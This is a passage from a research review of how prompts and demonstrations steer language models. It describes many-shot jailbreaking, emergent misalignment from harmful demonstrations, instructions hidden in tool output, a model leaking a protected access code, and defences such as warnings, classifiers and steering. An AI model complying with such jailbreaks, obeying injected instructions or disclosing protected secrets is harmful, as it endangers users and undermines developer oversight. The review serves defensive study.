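| Precise, with a 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Precise about three of the five numbers only | 3.2 | 44.0 |
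| Vague but certain to be relevant | 4.7 | 0.45 |

Only the description in the top row keeps a nearly constant value. A description with a small chance of being irrelevant loses most of its benefit at first, because the predictor can't check it. Its value recovers once demonstrations make checking possible. The vague description becomes almost worthless once there are demonstrations to learn from. "Do not be sycophantic" probably resembles the vague description, since it doesn't specify what a good reply would contain. The comparison is loose because these demonstrations help the predictor find the right answer, while a user's pressure or a run of bad examples leads away from it.

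Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models use descriptions as well as an ideal predictor would. They asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict the next number in a series, and stated in the prompt what the average was likely to be and how precise that estimate was. To an ideal predictor, the most precise descriptions were worth 34.6 demonstrations. They were worth less than a third of that to each of the five models tested without reasoning. With reasoning enabled, four of the six models predicted about as accurately as the ideal predictor.

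In a further test, the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong. The ideal value fell to 5.0, and it would have been only 0.3 for a predictor that never revised its trust in the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal with reasoning but reached a value of about 1 without it. Models that reason can therefore rely less on a description when the data contradict it, at least when the prompt states the risk as a number. A description's influence then depends on what comes after it, which is consistent with Bayes' theorem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding demonstrations to prompts that may not fit the case at hand, so that the model can check the instruction against them.

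### Beliefs in ordinary text

Conversations rarely consist of examples that one can count, so ordinary text has no obvious value for N in the belief-dynamics equation. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rated from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was, among other emotions. The ratings followed the plot. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose again after a rescue. A single sentence could shift the ratings a great deal or not at all, which the researchers note makes the accumulation of evidence hard to model directly.

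Steering the model towards one emotion also changed its ratings of others. Steering it towards sadness, for example, raised its ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. A map with only a few dimensions described the ratings well, and distances between emotions on the map had a correlation of 0.93 with distances calculated from human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion is. Side effects tended to be larger between emotions close together on the map.

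An equation with one persona and its complement cannot represent such side effects. If personas are related in the same way as emotions, an instruction against one trait could also shift neighbouring traits that the developer never mentioned. This may be why anti-sycophancy prompts also make models rely less on credible sources, although no experiment has yet mapped both tendencies in the same space.

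## Jailbreaks by example, and defences that change the input

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fill the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The crossover equation describes this kind of case, in which accumulating examples work against a trained tendency to refuse.

### How examples of compliance erode refusals

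Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied this attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024). On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The effect followed a power law. For n examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply was

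−log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K

A lower value means a more probable reply. The value cannot fall below K, however many examples are added. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, which the researchers call the intercept, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls.

Safety training raised the intercept, C, and left the exponent, α, roughly unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The probability of the harmful reply is then 0.03% after one example and 37% after 64. If training doubles C, the probability after one example drops to 0.00001%, so the model looks much safer in tests with short prompts. But the probability still reaches 37% after 256 examples. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). If training instead halved α and left C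 at 8, the probability after 256 examples would be 14%. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

Training against the attack had the same limitation. Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten bad examples, then tested them with up to 30. After this training, harmful replies started out less probable, but adding bad examples raised their probability at much the same rate as before. The study measured the probability of particular harmful texts, not how often a model complies.

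Six sets of harmless reasoning and trivia questions produced power laws of the same form. If a model learns from good and bad examples through the same mechanism, a defence that blocks the bad ones could also make the good ones less effective. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so the researchers expected the problem to grow with model size.

Some later commercial models have resisted better than that forecast implied. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples, and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B complied 63.5% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for Qwen2.5-7B at 32 examples (39.5% and 22.0%). The commercial services may also have had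 filters that lowered their rates. Resistance to many examples did not carry over to other attacks through the context. On one benchmark, attacks spread over several turns succeeded against GPT-4o 96% to 100% of the time.

### A warning that worked, and where it stood

Anthropic reported in its public summary of the 2024 paper *Many-shot jailbreaking* that one technique had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put a paragraph before the prompt telling the model that the coming question might try to trick it, that it was free to refuse, and that the question might also be harmless. After the prompt, they added a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. This is simpler than the summary's description of the technique as involving "classification and modification of the prompt", which sounds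 like a filter.

The warning was a behavioural instruction, and it worked against an attack with 205 examples. The figures cover only Claude 2.0 and requests involving deception, although the warning also kept the success rate of shorter attacks low.

Demonstrations did much worse in the same experiment. When Anil and colleagues placed 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time. Instructions may be stronger than demonstrations, but placement could also explain the gap, because the warning appeared both before and after the attack and the refusals only before it. They did not test the two halves of the warning separately.

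Chen and colleagues did vary the position of a single example of a refusal, using Llama-3.1-8B. The example lowered the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% at the start of the context, to 42.5% in the middle of the bad examples, and to 4.2% at the end, after the harmful request. A demonstration placed last can therefore be about as effective as the warning was.

When the refusal comes at the end, the model writes its reply directly after it and might just be repeating what it has read. But the same refusal placed after harmless questions hardly changed the answers. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 78.1% to 77.8%. The refusal's effect evidently depends on what the user asked.

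A theory that only counts examples can't explain why the position of a refusal matters, because it predicts that one refusal among 32 bad examples has the same influence wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues explain the attack as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example slightly shifts the model's activations. Their formula adds up the shifts from the bad examples and the refusal, so it doesn't predict an effect of order either.

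Position mattered for instructions as well. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave safety instructions to Qwen3.5-4B in a system prompt. When the attack came soon after the instructions, they protected the model about as well as specially trained additions to its weights. As the experimenters inserted more text from old books between the instructions and the attack, the protection shrank, until the model did worse than with no instructions. The closing reminder may therefore have accounted for most of the 2024 warning's effect.

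### The same harmful answers as demonstrations or documents

Bad examples can also affect replies to unrelated questions. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model that picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. They first found it after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can produce it too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked whether reading the harmful text is enough to cause it.

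The experiment used sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about finance or extreme sports. In one condition, each answer followed a user's question as if an assistant had given it, and the prompt ended with a space for the next reply. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. The model then answered 64 further questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies, and a coherent reply with an alignment score below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned.

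With ten separate sets of answers per topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave these rates of misaligned replies.

| Harmful answers about | As demonstrations | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if it had been given the demonstrations, and learning a few basic phrases if it had been given the documents. People who rated a sample without knowing the condition found nearly the same rates as Claude did.

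Question-and-answer formatting did not cause the gap. When Liu and colleagues kept that format but labelled the finance answers as negative examples or as cases involving other people, the rate of misaligned replies was below 1%. With a log of an assistant's past replies, it was 3.9%. Adding a request to continue in the same way raised the rate to 52.3% for the log and from 0% to 68.0% for the documents. The same request produced no misaligned replies when the advice was safe.

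So the harmful content mattered only when something in the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which an assistant's past answers are evidence about the assistant, and a document is evidence mainly about its author. But as Liu and colleagues point out, ordinary instruction following also predicts the result for explicit requests, since following a pattern produces harm only when the pattern is harmful. The result also means that presenting text as a document offers little protection when another part of the prompt asks the model to imitate it.

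The source of the text mattered in some models. In the finance test, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time when it was asked to continue after answers in earlier assistant messages, but only 1.0% of the time when the same answers appeared as tool output. Gemini followed the answers from both sources.

A system-level label removed the effect in Gemini. Liu and colleagues left the user's message unchanged and added a system message marking the harmful material as untrusted evidence. Without the system message, 40.0% to 56.2% of replies were misaligned, depending on the topic and the attack. With it, none of the 105 replies in any of the four comparisons was misaligned. However, the system message changed both what the text counted as and which instruction had priority. The study also fixed the attacks in advance and did not try adapting them to the label.

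### Models that showed no difference

Only some of the models showed the framing effect. In Grok 4.1, finance demonstrations led to misaligned replies 10.9% of the time, and documents never did. In a short test with 16 questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either condition. Most of the open Qwen and Mistral models refused or wrote incoherent text when given the demonstrations, even with 128 examples. Their results can't show whether framing affects them, because a label can't prevent misaligned replies that the examples never produce.

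More examples also weakened the effect in Gemini. On the finance questions, the misalignment rate was about 40% with two to eight demonstrations but 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern, but Anil and colleagues mostly looked at compliance with harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues at replies to unrelated questions. The decline also comes from a single set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt may explain it.

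### Filtering, and what each defence costs

Warnings and labels both leave the harmful text in place. A warning adds an opposing influence, while a label changes how the model treats the text. A filter uses a separate classifier, trained to recognise harmful content, which can block a request or stop a reply regardless of what the answering model would have done.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers screened the user's input and the model's output separately, and cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced a weakness to this separation, because an input and an output could each look harmless alone but be harmful together. The newer system judges the two together. Its first stage uses little compute, checking every exchange by reading Claude's internal activations and passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger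 second stage. Because the activations exist only once Claude has started to process the text, the system no longer filters text before the model reads it.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but no method that worked on all the target questions. Expert testers had found such methods against an earlier two-stage version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

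The table compares the defences. The models and attacks differ from row to row, so it doesn't rank them.

| Defence | Harmful replies or successful attacks | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before and after the prompt (Claude 2.0) | From 61% to 2% | Not measured |
| One refusal after the request (Llama-3.1-8B) | From 63.5% to 4.2% | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another |
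| System message marking text as evidence (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | From 40–56% to 0% | No loss in a test of finding a fact in the marked text |
| First Constitutional Classifiers (Claude) | From 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computation |
| Newer classifiers (Claude) | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of harmless queries refused, about 1% more computation |

The refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. Llama's come from tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, whereas the classifiers' come from real traffic, most of which looks nothing like an attack. The rates can therefore be compared only within a row, and the single refusal changed them very little. Training Llama against such attacks increased wrongful refusals much more. One method in the same study raised them from 9.0% to 28.0% on the first test, and the attack still succeeded a quarter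 of the time.

Researchers know only roughly how much ordinary safety instructions increase refusals of harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja's trained additions raised such refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points, somewhat more than their system prompts did. The 2024 warning included a note to Claude that a question might well be harmless, which may have limited unnecessary refusals, but Anil and colleagues left that trade-off to future work.

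Filters that redirect a request instead of refusing it have another drawback, which is that the user gets a reply from a less capable model. According to an Anthropic help page, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and an Opus model may answer the ones they flag. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced these switches on biology questions by about 85%, mainly to spare people with ordinary questions about health or coursework. Filters also need updating when someone gets past them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one previously successful jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not cover new techniques.

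Other developers' safeguards also use computation. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment, which *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes as requiring significant computation.

A label that stops a model from continuing harmful examples might also stop it from continuing examples that the user wants it to imitate, such as three old product descriptions that set the style for a fourth. These experiments did not test for that, but they did show that the model could still use facts from labelled text. Liu and colleagues had Gemini extract a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted text, and it succeeded in all 64 trials of every protected condition. One attack on the unprotected model cut its success to 15 in 64.

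## Why instructions lose force: distance, negation and conflicting sources

In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, the same safety instruction protected Qwen3.5-4B less as more text came between the instruction and the attack. Instructions also often fail when they name what they forbid or when another message asks for the opposite. Researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses by strengthening the instruction, either with reminders or by intervening inside the model.

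### Attention decay

Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to all the tokens so far, and the weights sum to 1. Let π be the share that falls on the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, π for a 100-token system prompt would be 50% in a 200-token context and 5% in a 2,000-token context.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked π in LLaMA2-7B and found a different pattern, which they called attention decay. In the head they plotted, π stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly, π would have fallen steadily throughout. They suggest that the model's own words stay within a narrow range of internal representations, which the user's words widen.

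In one experiment, two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to respond with joy. At each round, researchers replaced the user's message with a test question, and a program checked whether the reply followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which it had never seen, presumably because the other copy's messages served as examples of following it.

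Their remedy, split-softmax, raises π to a power k between 0 and 1 and rescales the weights to match:

new weight = old weight · π^k / π, for tokens in the system prompt

new weight = old weight · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), for all other tokens

Setting k = 1 changes nothing, while at k = 0.5 a system prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%. Li and colleagues report that this method gave a better trade-off between following instructions and general performance than repeating the system prompt before every user message. But they measured attention in one model and drift mainly in another, and showed only that both change over a conversation, so it is unclear how much of the drift attention decay causes.

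### Finding the rule, ranking it and acting on it

A model that breaks a distant rule has not necessarily lost track of it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, placed a rule in the system prompt, inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges, and ended with a user request that conflicted with the rule. Some rules concerned format, such as letter case or the number of bullet points, and others protected a secret. When a reply broke the rule, a model acting as judge read the written reasoning and assigned the failure to one of three types:

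- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates the rule.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning mentions the rule but misses the conflict or gives priority to the wrong instruction.
- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply breaks the rule anyway.

Failures generally became more common with distance, and their type changed. On format rules with no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly gave priority to the wrong instruction. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed to mention the rule in its reasoning. Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. On secrets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly had realisation failures, in which the reasoning includes the rule but the answer breaks it. In one example, the system prompt prohibited a model from revealing an access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The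 model's reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but its pseudocode contained the code. These categories are approximate because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

A smaller test shows that a model can still find a rule it no longer follows. Gemma's system prompt required it to respond only in English, and the user's final message asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it almost always answered correctly, even after eight exchanges. Attention decay therefore leaves the rule accessible but seems to weaken its influence while the model is doing another task.

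Kariyappa and Suh used this result to build two remedies. Their input monitor uses the same model to check, in parallel with the main reply, whether the latest message conflicts with an earlier rule. If there is a conflict, the system discards the reply, adds a warning after the message and generates a new reply. Their output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The output monitor reduced violations of format rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a speed test with Gemma, it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

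A fixed reminder of the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, also sharply reduced violations of format rules, which fits the earlier finding that a refusal works best at the end of the context. But the reminder made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable to an attacker who revised the request after each failure. Against such attacks on GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut the success rate by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the remaining problem was mostly that the model didn't act on the warning. False alarms affected at most 2.4% of harmless requests in Gemma and GPT-5.3 but reached 20.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the output monitor.

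### Naming what the model must avoid

People who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of it, an effect psychologists call "ironic rebound". Something similar could happen in a language model, because an instruction not to say "Paris" puts the word into the context. The meaning of the instruction makes the word less likely, but mentioning it may make it more likely.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the balance in Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, P₀ is the probability that the model gives that answer when nothing forbids it. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The probability of a violation rose with P₀:

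P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8. The bans had some effect even in the second group, since the model would otherwise have used those words at least 80% of the time. But they failed most often for the words the model was most likely to use without a ban.

In a minority of cases, the bans backfired and made the forbidden word more likely. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. When the word had been unlikely to begin with, failures typically involved backfiring. For these words, the ban raised the probability by an average of 0.41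 in 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 0.02 in 942 successes. These changes roughly cancel out, so banning an unlikely word barely changed its probability on average.

The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this imbalance alone does not explain the failures. The difference emerged in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward components, which process each position separately, pushed harder towards the word in failures. Rana recommends instructions that don't name the word, such as "Use only general geographic terms", but did not test them.

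Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied what happens when other text follows the ban. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured the probability of X. Their measure of rebound is

log₂ P(X after this much text) − average log₂ P(X after the longest texts)

A rebound of 3 bits means that X is eight times as probable as after the longest texts. By this measure, rebound was strongest soon after the ban and then faded, although the paper's summary describes it as intensifying with longer distractors. In eight models it halved within the shortest quarter of the distractor lengths. This could also happen without any ironic effect, because a model may be more likely to use any word it has just read. A better test compares the ban with a neutral prompt of the same length. Mann and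 colleagues included such prompts, but their main results rely on the comparison with long texts.

Neither study is a good guide to current models. GPT-OSS-20B, the most recent large model in the rebound study, showed little or no rebound, and most of the others were old or very small. Newer models also follow many prohibitions well. In *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, users asked for things that the system prompt prohibited. GPT 5.4 followed rules about wording, language and format, including bans on specific words, 97.9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed them 91.7% of the time.

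Bans on tools, such as search or email functions, were less reliable. On average, 32 model configurations obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. If naming the forbidden thing were the main problem, models should have broken the named-tool ban more often. A ban on all tools may conflict more with what the user wants done, much as Rana's bans failed most often on the most natural answers. GPT 5.4 obeyed every kind of tool restriction in the test.

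### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rank the system prompt above the user's message, as the instruction hierarchy requires. They put one instruction in the system prompt, such as to write at least 10 sentences, and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as to write fewer than 5. They tried each instruction in both positions, for a total of 1,200 combinations of task and rules. The six models followed single instructions 75% to 91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt only 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

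The models' defaults often mattered more than the source of the instruction. All six preferred lowercase to capitals, and all tended to avoid keywords that one instruction required and the other forbade. So a negative instruction can prevail when it agrees with what a model would do anyway.

Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised obedience from 47.0% to 63.8% in GPT-4o, but only from 10.1% to 11.8% in Qwen. Labelling the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stating which had priority worked much better, raising obedience from 14.2% to 75.8% in Llama-3.1-70B. Stating the priority in the user's message was at least as effective, with obedience reaching 79.7%. The models could evidently follow an explicit ranking, but did not reliably infer one from the message roles.

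The published version, *Control Illusion* (2026), reports that cues such as authority, expertise and majority opinion influenced models more than the system and user roles did. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three open models on the more detailed prompts. In the tests of social cues, both instructions were in the user's message, with one attributed to, for example, a chief executive and the other to an intern. The table shows how often each model followed only the instruction meant to have priority.

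| Source with priority | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10.8% | 8.9% | 17.8% |
| Higher authority | 50.6% | 33.7% | 60.8% |
| Greater expertise | 55.6% | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Majority | 60.4% | 37.2% | 58.0% |

A model that ignored the social cues would follow each instruction equally often, so at most half the time. The Llama models exceeded that limit, most clearly with the majority cue in the smaller model and the authority cue in the larger one. Qwen did not, so its results are not evidence that the cues had any effect.

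The low rates of following the system prompt may partly reflect order, because the user's instruction always came last. *How Language Models Choose Sides* addresses this by comparing such conflicts with a control in which both instructions arrive through the same channel. Some of its eight models gave the system prompt extra weight, some gave it none, and some followed it even less often than the control predicted. Llama-3.1-8B was the most extreme of the last group, following the system prompt in 10% of conflicts.

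### Newer models and instructions in tool output

Many newer models do much better. In the HiddenLayer test, compliance with the system prompt averaged 84.6% across the 32 configurations. The test also included instructions hidden in tool output, such as an email the user had asked the model to summarise. A model passed if it did not follow them. The last two columns of the table show the effect of a detailed warning in the system prompt about hidden instructions.

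| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output, no warning | User over tool output, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite were about equally vulnerable without a warning, but adding one prevented most of the failures in one model and almost none in the other. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's failure rate whether a stronger instruction will help. Resistance also varied with the type of hidden instruction. Models refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time when the tool output contained an instruction to switch.

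Stronger wording also helped models follow system prompt rules when users asked them to break them. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. When the prompt also scripted a refusal, the score fell to 85.0%, but models then had to give that refusal to pass, so they may not have broken the original rule more often. All these tests used a single user message, so they don't show how well models keep following the rules over a conversation.

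### Training on conflicts

Developers can train a model on conflicting instructions and reward it for following the one with priority. Geng and colleagues found that when GPT-4o openly acknowledged a conflict, it almost never followed the user's instruction, which they attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. When they themselves fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four types of conflict and tested it on two others, the gains were inconsistent.

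Training a model to reason about which instructions take priority seems to generalise better. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning for this and reports gains of about 20 percentage points on conflicting instructions. The training also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks and hidden instructions by up to 20 points, although it did not include such attacks.

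### Amplifying the system prompt

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and increases the system prompt's effect on each token. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice at every step, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method, a form of contrastive decoding, then combines the two runs' scores, z, for each possible next token:

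final score = z(developer's prompt) + α · [ z(developer's prompt) − z(default prompt) ]

The strength α is 0 in normal use. Because differences between scores are log-odds, the method multiplies the system prompt's effect on the log-odds by 1 + α. Suppose the odds that a reply opens with a refusal are 1 to 10 under the default prompt and 1 to 2 under the developer's prompt, a fivefold increase. Setting α to 1 multiplies the odds by five again, making them 5 to 2. The method only amplifies a prompt's existing effect, so it can't restore an instruction that no longer has one. It would also magnify the overshoot of an instruction such as "do not be sycophantic".

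On IFEval, a test of precise formatting instructions, α = 1 raised accuracy by 8.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 1.1 to 2.5 points in the other four models. With α = 2, accuracy fell below the baseline in four of the five. The effect was larger when the system prompt opposed the model's training to be helpful. When Qwen-2.5-14B was told to play a student who is weak at mathematics, it still solved 91% of the problems by default, but only 31.5% with α = 1.

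Restricting an assistant to one subject shows the cost. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Setting | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| α = 3, contrasted with an "overly helpful" prompt | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

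Amplifying the difference from a generic assistant made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Contrasting the system prompt with a description of the specific fault avoided most of the wrongful refusals but gave little protection against disguised questions. Both versions roughly double the computation and require access to the model's token scores.

### Steering at inference time

Zeng and colleagues intervene inside the model with a method they call V-Steer. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token in the context:

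output = Σ (attention weight of token t) · (value vector of token t)

Unlike split-softmax, which changes the weights, V-Steer changes the vectors. It multiplies those of the system prompt's rule by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25, but only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the rule to the model's predicted next token. Emphasising the rule in words barely changed the pattern of these heads, which may explain why emphasis helped so little. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised three open models' obedience to the system prompt from 4–18% to 70–92%.

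Zeng and colleagues also compared it with a training method, HieraCRO, on IHEval, a broader test of conflicts between sources. The table gives overall scores out of 100.

| Model | No intervention | Hierarchy explained in the prompt | HieraCRO training | V-Steer with the same explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
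| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 41.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 46.5 | 47.6 |

Explaining the hierarchy lowered the score in three of the four models. V-Steer roughly matched training in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. It slowed text generation by 1%, whereas steering the attention weights made generation 2.4 times slower.

V-Steer requires the conflicting passages to be identified. Applying it to the whole system prompt and the whole user message removes this requirement, but it also reduces the influence of the user's question, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. A milder setting limited the loss to 1.9 points and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the system prompt and the user's message did not conflict, V-Steer lowered IHEval scores by an average of 2 points, but by 7.5 and 8.6 points on the two safety tests.

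Marking the passages may be hard to avoid. *Who is In Charge?* describes an earlier attempt to strengthen the hierarchy by adding a single direction to the model's activations. This strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, whether from the system prompt or the user, and even random directions increased compliance. V-Steer doesn't identify which source has authority either. When Zeng and colleagues marked the intern's instruction for strengthening and the chief executive's for weakening, Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive 17.3% of the time instead of 50.6%.

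## Persona drift and goal drift in long interactions

Over a long interaction, the developer's instructions become a small part of the context. Persona drift occurs when a model's character or manner moves away from the one it was assigned or trained to have. Goal drift is the corresponding change in the goals pursued by an agent, which is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. Both can happen without a jailbreak attempt.

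### The assistant as a direction in activation space

Post-training gives a chatbot a default character, the helpful assistant, which it adopts even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) represent this character. They compared it with 275 others, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under varied system prompts, and a judge model discarded answers that did not express the role. They then averaged each model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

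The largest difference among these vectors was almost the same in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

u = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A model's position is how far its activations lie along u. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The direction seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant, because steering base models along it made their text more likely to describe helpful people such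 as therapists and consultants.

The researchers had other models play users to see which conversations move a model along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four kinds of conversation. The tested models stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature tended to cause drift, while requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model in its usual range.

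Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the latest user message, not on the model's previous position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This evidence is not decisive, because the latest message also reflects what came earlier in the conversation. But one conversation with Qwen fits their conclusion. A jailbreak had made the model act as a broker of inside information, and several ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

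Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52), but the particular role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues limited the movement with activation capping, which sets a floor τ for the position on the axis. With u scaled to length 1, each activation v becomes

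v′ = v − min(⟨v, u⟩ − τ, 0) · u

If the floor is 5, an activation at position 7 stays there and one at position 2 moves up to 5. This edit changes only activations below the floor, whereas the one Karvonen and Marks used against hiring bias always moved activations to a midpoint. The researchers set the floor near the assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

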